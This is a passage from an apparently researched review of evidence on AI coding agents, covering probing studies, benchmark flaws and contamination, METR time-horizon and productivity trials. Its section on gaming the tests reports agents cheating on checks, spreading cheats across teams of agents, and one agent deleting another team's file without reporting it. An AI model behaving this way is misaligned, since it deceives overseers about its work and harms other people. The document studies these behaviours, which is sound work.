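Coding agents usually describe what they changed and why. If those descriptions come from the same kind of process as the false explanation of the sum, a reviewer cannot treat them as a record of how the agent reached its decision. One sum in an older model doesn't show how often this happens, but the code and its test results are safer evidence than the agent's account of them.

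### Good predictions without the law

Yann LeCun claims that a reliable agent needs a world model. The history of astronomy suggests that good predictions are not always a sign of having one. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he knew that orbits are ellipses, but he did not know the law of gravity that explains them. Isaac Newton later found that law, which also explains much else.

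Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law from the orbits should have needed few examples, but its answers were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted those answers, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance between the planet and its sun plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple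 system that had been given the true masses and positions, so the test was a fair one.

Vafa and colleagues prefer this kind of test to probes because several different descriptions of the world may be readable from a model's activity, and a probe cannot show which one the model will rely on in a new task. In Othello, their models chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers retrained the models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The models had apparently kept track of only as much of the board as was needed for the next move.

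An incomplete world model, such as this partial board, can still help with other tasks. A model that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same kind of network trained only on the new task.

The failure with gravity also depended on how Vafa's team had set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the team had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu's team gave it ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When this network was given 100 past positions, they used probes to find the dimensions of an ellipse in its activity. When it was given only the last two, which are too few to fit an ellipse,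 they found Newton's forces.

So a network of this type can represent the law if its design favors doing so. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not edit the network's activity, so they did not show that the network uses the information the probes found. The network that represented ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for prediction did not favor the deeper law.

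Vafa's team also ran a small test on three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a list of positions and a few of the forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the team did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so the models failed to recognise that the law applied. A coding agent could similarly recite a design rule but fail to recognise that it applies to the program it is working on.

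### Models at work on real code

The strongest recent evidence that coding agents keep track of their programs comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). They recorded the internal activity of two open models during 22,714 attempts to repair or extend real software, and trained simple probes to predict from it whether the code at each step would pass its tests. Given one moment when the code would pass and another when it would fail, the probe for the better model scored the passing moment higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and for probes trained on shuffled answers. Probes trained on one set of tasks also worked on another, though less well.

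Silva and colleagues also found that probes could predict, better than chance, whether the code would pass about 25 steps later. They take this as a sign that the agent represents programs it has not yet written, but there are simpler explanations. A typical attempt had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code may often have been unchanged 25 steps later. The probes may also have picked up how hard the task was. Even the result for the current code could partly reflect test output that the agent had already read. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the agents use any of this information.

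The best evidence for shortcuts includes interventions. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each. One version had a misleading name or comment, such as one that mentioned odd numbers when the code tested for even ones. The other changed the code but kept the original words. Four open models had to predict what each function would return. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the words and the code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers matched what the words suggested.

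To see how this happened, the researchers ran a model on both versions of a function and copied its activity at one token and one layer from the first run into the second. Copying the activity at the changed word in an early layer, or at the last token in a late layer, usually shifted the model's preference all the way to the other answer. Both results are unsurprising, since the first is much like changing the word back and the second is much like copying the answer. In the middle layers, however, one or a few tokens of code accounted for about half of the effect, which shows that the misleading word had changed how the model represented the code itself.

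The size of the drop should be discounted somewhat. The team kept only functions whose altered versions misled at least one of the models, which inflates the average drop. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and could not run the code. People make the same mistake. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) cites research in which misleading cues gave programmers a false first impression of a program. It argues that nobody should expect people or models to ignore names, and that what matters is whether they change their minds when other evidence conflicts with the names.

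Following the words is sometimes right. If a function called "is_even" returns true for odd numbers, the code is probably wrong, and a test based on the name would catch the error.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, found some of each. They studied the jobs that variables do in a program, such as adding up a total or remembering the smallest value so far. Probes could identify these jobs in five open models, and replacing the variables' names with neutral ones made little difference, so the models were not relying on those names alone. They then edited programs so that a variable no longer did its job. Given the original and edited versions together, the probes scored the original higher 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text. But given the edited version alone, the probes still classified the variable as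 doing its old job in about 70% of cases.

Vasson and colleagues also tried to make models use variables in a particular way by changing the models' internal activity. This sometimes worked, and in one case it turned an empty function into a working search, but more often it broke the program. The targeted changes were not clearly better than random ones at altering a variable's role while leaving a program that passed its tests. The models contain information about what variables do, but the team could not show that this information controls the code the models write.

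### Why this does not settle how agents perform

The experiments with Othello, Karel and addition do not fit the strong form of the pattern-based account, in which an LLM contains only associations between words. The models have partial pictures of the world, which are often just good enough for what their training rewarded, along with many shortcuts. They do not seem to have a single, consistent picture that they apply to every task.

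It is hard to predict from these findings how a software project that lasts for months will turn out. A shortcut does lasting damage only if nothing corrects it. An agent that relies on an outdated comment may discover the error as soon as it runs the program, but if no test covers that behaviour, it may build on the error for weeks.

An accurate picture of the code isn't enough either, because an agent might declare the job finished even when its internal activity shows that its program is about to fail. Researchers have done most of this work on small open models because they need access to a model's internal numbers, which few people outside the leading companies have for the strongest models. On long projects, success may depend as much on the length of the work, the quality of the checks and the help an agent gets as on anything a probe can find.

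## Coding benchmarks and measures of task length

Much of the evidence about how well agents do software work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic check. For about two years the standard coding benchmark was SWE-bench, which researchers built in 2023 from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects.

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen, all of which must pass. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else.

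In the first trials of SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the issues. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set, on which GPT-4o scored 33%. The best score rose to 74.9% by August 2025 and to 80.9% six months later.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

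To find out whether the slowdown after August 2025 was due to the models or to the tasks, OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws and that OpenAI had stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

The most common flaw was that tests required details missing from the issue. One task asked for a change to how the tool Pyreverse draws diagrams of a program. The hidden tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", so an agent failed if it solved the problem but gave its function another name. Other tests checked for extra features. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a patch that fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the agent saw only one.

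The 138 tasks made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and 59.4% of them were flawed, so at least about 16% of the benchmark was flawed. Without luck or inside knowledge, an agent could hardly score much above 84%, and the leading agents had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, but its page for *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

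Some models' training data contained test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these needed a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and each reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the fix, including the line numbers.

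The pattern-based account predicts this kind of recall. But a model that can recite some of the fixes may still have worked out most of the others. OpenAI found evidence that exposure to a problem made a model more likely to solve it, but did not estimate how many points this added to scores.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and in a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts its advice to switch.

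If that estimate is right, an agent that solved every sound task would score about 70%. At least 10 of the 80.3 points must therefore have come from broken tasks, so faults in a benchmark can raise a score as well as lower it. Some of those points probably came from tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Even so, most of the rise is probably real. The broken tasks were there from the start, so they can't easily explain a gain of 57 points on the same tasks. Contamination could explain more of it, since newer models train on newer text, but OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But with the best score at 80% and nearly a third of the tasks in doubt, the benchmark is no longer much use for comparing leading models.

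### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

A patch can pass fair tests and still be one that maintainers would reject. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

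The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which patches were written by people. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the models, the acceptance score averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

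Maintainers gave the main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed every test but did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got many more patches past the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of these for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was clearly worse than the Claude models.

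The steering an agent needs depends on which of these reasons applies. If an agent doesn't know a project's conventions, a maintainer can explain them in a comment or write them down once for every later task. An agent that misses the point of the issue may lack ability. METR does not claim that its results show a limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after a review.

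The study has other limits. It covers no 2026 models, the maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally use, and the jobs were small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much harder tasks, with more than 500 changed lines on average, but it covered only one model and METR's own staff reviewed the work. In the newer study, acceptance appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be chance, when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, so the trend is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

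### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure how big a job an agent can do, which a benchmark percentage doesn't show. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

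P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

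Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is about 1.75 halvings shorter than 27 hours, so the model would complete it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.05)), or about 74%. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 5.4 hours and 90% on tasks of about 2.1 hours. The assumed slope is close to what METR's figures imply. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites estimates of 16 hours or more at 50% success and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, the slope would be between 0.57 and 0.69.

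People often misread these numbers. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and an agent may need much less time, so the figure doesn't mean that the model works for that long before it stops. It also doesn't mean that the model can do every task that takes a person less time than that.

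METR published its latest results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year (METR, 2026).

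The November report also included work that is harder to score, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results agree with those of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did all the engineering for a research paper but showed poor research judgement.

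### Doubts about the horizons

Critics object first that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection to a chart that people share as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 and 41 times as long as what OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's work. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from a different index of ability, so the ratios are rough, but the conversion is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

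Part of the gap may come from whom METR timed. They were often contractors, who started each task without an employee's knowledge of the code. An employee who knows the company's code may finish in an hour what would take a newcomer a day. If so, an hour of an employee's work is harder for an agent than an hour on METR's scale, because the agent is also a newcomer. METR has partly conceded that its tasks were unrealistic by adding open-ended ones, and its study of maintainers advised forecasters to treat benchmarks as "one piece of evidence".

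Another problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the tasks that determined the results in the original collection took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a collection, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to half, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. METR (2026) found that correcting a single mistake in its statistical model shortened the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

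METR responded by adding the harder tasks that it used in November. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks, and each task takes 32 hours, the evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Evaluators can instead estimate how long a person would need, but this adds to the uncertainty.

The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks, since METR often has only a few successful attempts to average. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. If the people METR timed were on average faster or slower than typical by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of about 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed made the horizons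 28% to 47% longer, because the tasks were harder than the average successful time suggested.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. This would be expected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The growth rate could be affected if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

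A steady doubling time does not mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every unit represents the same improvement.

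The evidence for rapid progress on checkable tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of task length in hours. The chart can't show whether an agent could do next week's work at a given company.

### How errors add up

The horizon is defined at 50% success, a rate few employers would accept. How much human guidance an agent needs depends on how reliable it is over many steps.

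Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Someone who wants at least a 95% chance of a correct result could let the agent take five steps between checks at 99% reliability, or 51 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent work about ten times as long between checks.

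However, agents correct some of their errors by running the program, seeing that it fails and trying again. Suppose the agent with 90% reliability notices four out of five failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and all ten succeed about 75% of the time instead of 35%. Tests that caught every failure would raise this to 90%, the same improvement as cutting the agent's error rate tenfold.

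Errors are often not independent, either. An agent that misreads the request at the beginning may get every step wrong for the same reason, while one that reads it correctly may get them all right. In the extreme case, all ten steps succeed 90% of the time, but retrying doesn't help in the other 10%, because the agent repeats the misreading and any tests it writes contain the same mistake. Someone with a separate understanding of the request has to notice the error, which a person can do quickly by looking at the agent's plan before it starts.

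METR's figures offer a rough check on the simple calculation. If agents made uncorrected errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, their success rate on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of h. In METR's estimates, it is closer to a quarter or a fifth, so success falls off more gradually with length than a constant error rate would imply. One explanation is that agents repair some of their mistakes as they go. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so agents fail some short ones and complete some long ones.

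The arithmetic depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how often the checks catch them, not on whether the agent is intelligent.

### Gaming the tests

The calculation about self-correction assumes that the agent uses the checks to find its mistakes. Sometimes the agent instead passes a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure, which is known as gaming the tests or reward hacking. A crude example is writing a program that recognises the test's inputs and prints the expected answers.

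In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

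Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This met the request, but no sensible employee would have done it that way.

The range from 0.8% to 62.8% shows that LLMs do not inevitably cheat often. The rates may not hold in other settings, though. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so models can't have trained on them, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the ways to cheat. If the 0.8% rate did hold in daily work, there would be a 55% chance that a company's agents would cheat on at least one of 100 tasks.

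Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work.

Cheating is hard to count because human evaluators miss cases, and so do the AI models that often do the judging. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in an existing set of coding tasks so that a program can tell for certain whether an agent used one. The method is reliable for the planted cheats but cannot count the ones that agents invent.

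SWE-bench hides its tests, which makes some kinds of cheating harder, but an agent may still be able to look up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that found information they were not meant to have and would not have had in real work. Searching the training data for contamination would miss such cases, because an agent can find the answer while working on the task even if the model never saw it in training.

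Cheating also makes horizons look longer. Metavert reports that on METR tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If the share were 16% at every task length, a measured success rate of 50% would really be 42%. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, a horizon of 27 hours would shrink to about 17. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference amounts to less than three months of progress.

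The consequences are more serious for companies that want agents to check one another, as the teams of reviewing agents behind Claude Code do. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, while similar agents rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Companies can limit the damage by removing rejected work from the shared record, so that other agents don't see it, and by hiding some tests from all agents.

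## Experiments with working programmers

Benchmarks measure what an agent does by itself, but most programmers work alongside one, so employers also want to know how much faster a person is with AI. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who avoid it wouldn't measure this reliably, because the two groups may also differ in skill or in the work they do. A randomised controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition.

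### Early trials of code completion

The first trials are out of date because they tested early coding assistants, chiefly GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as a programmer typed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 trial in which programmers with Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without. They object that this task was unlike most software work and probably close to much of the model's training data.

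*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. The results also varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes for a project, rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Less experienced developers gained more, according to MIT Sloan. The companies designed and ran the trials themselves, and Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

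Becker and Rush, who worked at METR, saw another weakness in these trials. A count of pull requests can rise because AI leads people to split their work into smaller pieces, even if they get no more done. For their own trial, they had developers list their tasks in advance, then measured how long each one took.

### METR's 2025 trial

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that they knew well. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, mostly jobs of up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110.

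When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They didn't have to use it if they thought it wouldn't help. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Becker and colleagues then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

log T = a + bA + c log F + error

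T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The effect of AI on the time is e^b − 1. The equation includes the forecast because the tasks in the AI condition were, by chance, slightly harder. Tasks with AI took 34% longer before this adjustment and 19% longer after it, with an interval from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could have been negligible or twice as large.

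The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. That means they thought a task needing 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119. Their forecasts did predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not bad judges of time in general. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

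Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers' optimism probably kept them using the AI when it wasn't helping. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and complicated. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd line of code must stay so that old data still works. The study included too few tasks to make any of these explanations certain.

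Only the unreliability is clearly a fault of the model. Even a brilliant new contractor wouldn't know about the odd line, and an expert can easily spend longer briefing a newcomer and checking their work than doing the job alone. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor.

Another participant maintained a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. The agent was supposed to write many tests, but it didn't follow conventions that were obvious from the neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the instructions. With better instructions, it wrote three or four good tests in a row and then made mistakes again. The job took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the expected hour. On another task, a model kept adding a numbered constant to a new feature because older features of that kind had one, although the specification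 did not include it. The pattern-based account predicts this kind of mistake. The maintainer enjoyed getting the agent to do the work, which felt like a game, but doubted afterwards that using it had saved any time.

### Felt speed and measured speed

People can be wrong about their own speed because they never do the same task both with and without AI. A task may also feel quicker because it takes less effort. Some developers in the trial said working with AI was easier, though METR could not tell whether they were giving up speed to make the work easier.

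Surveys are therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but without AI they would not have built it at all.

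Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but nobody had measured the respondents' gains.

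A developer can also be right about working faster but overlook the added burden on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites records from the analytics company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers. Individuals kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. These records come from ordinary work, not a trial, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

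### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The following February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

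METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight out of ten tasks and 90% on the other two. The average saving per task is 22%, but if developers withhold those two tasks, the trial measures 5%.

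The other problems affect the result in different ways:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic AI users refused to take part | Makes it too small |
| Developers withheld tasks they wanted AI for | Makes it too small |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably makes it too small, by giving people less reason to accept work without AI |
| Some developers never finished their tasks without AI | Makes it too small if these were the slowest tasks |
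| Some did other work while agents ran | Unclear: counting the agent's running time makes it too small, but leaving out the time lost in switching tasks makes it too large |
| The quality of the finished work differed | Unclear: better work with AI hides some of its value, and worse work exaggerates it |

METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The withheld tasks and missing people seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

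*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for evidence about the work missing from the trial. Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time taken by 6%. On tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, the reduction was 12%, and the developer who benefited most saved about 25%. TFD estimated a saving of 20% by assuming that half the work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD makes clear that this is a rough guess, and it chose the one-hour cutoff partly because that cutoff produced a larger difference. But the data don't contain the dramatic savings that many developers report, so if those savings are real, they must come mostly from work that the trial didn't include.

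### What the trials can and cannot show

Both sides have read too much into these numbers. In July 2025 Fortune presented the slowdown as a challenge to the belief that AI makes workplaces more efficient. Becker and colleagues had warned that they were not claiming AI fails to speed up most software developers, let alone people in other jobs, and they thought it might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. After the follow-up, enthusiasts announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects them but overstates the case by saying that developers won't work without AI, when METR was describing a minority.

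The trials compare people using a tool with similar people working without it, so they don't measure what the tool can do alone. In 2025 METR also ran agents without human help on tasks from several of the trial's projects. The agents often got the main function right, but left out documentation and important tests or broke the projects' style rules. An AI may slow down an expert who has to tidy up its work and still be useful to someone with no expert available.

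These results also don't show whether the AI is intelligent. A spreadsheet makes an accountant much faster without understanding anything, and a brilliant contractor new to the code might well slow down a developer who has known it for five years. A slowdown is evidence against the claim that agents could already replace those developers on those projects, but it doesn't show whether the agents lacked ability or only information.

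No published randomised trial seems to have measured how much the agents of late 2026 speed up working programmers. In May, Demirer and colleagues called the evidence on agents "limited and mixed". Developers in their own GitHub study chose whether to use AI, so the study was not a randomised trial. It also covered four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

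*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers as Microsoft introduced Claude Code and its own Copilot agent early in the year. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests. According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, the gain appeared only with sustained use and exceeded 50% for people who used an agent five days a week. Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so some of that difference may exist because those with more suitable work used them more. Larridin, a software vendor, notes the study's caution that merged pull requests aren't the same as value delivered.

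*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the field experiments compare having AI with not having it. An employer therefore couldn't use even a perfect trial of this kind to work out how much a better model would add.

Few of the trials follow the code after its author has finished. Borg (2025) did so in an experiment with 151 participants, almost all professionals. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others then developed one of the resulting programs further, assigned at random, without using AI. Code that people had written with AI was not significantly harder to extend. This is some reassurance about the assistants of that time, but the experiment didn't cover large programs that agents write with little supervision.

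### Whether people learn less when AI helps

Anyone who directs an AI agent has to understand the work well enough to notice mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI keeps people from gaining that understanding. They did the research at Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in finding that it doesn't.

In one experiment, 52 programmers worked on two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper on the experiment gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, though it reports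 17%. The largest gap was on debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Four participants let it write everything and scored 39% on average. Seven asked it only about concepts and scored 65%, and they took less than three minutes longer. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people who ask good questions may learn more anyway.

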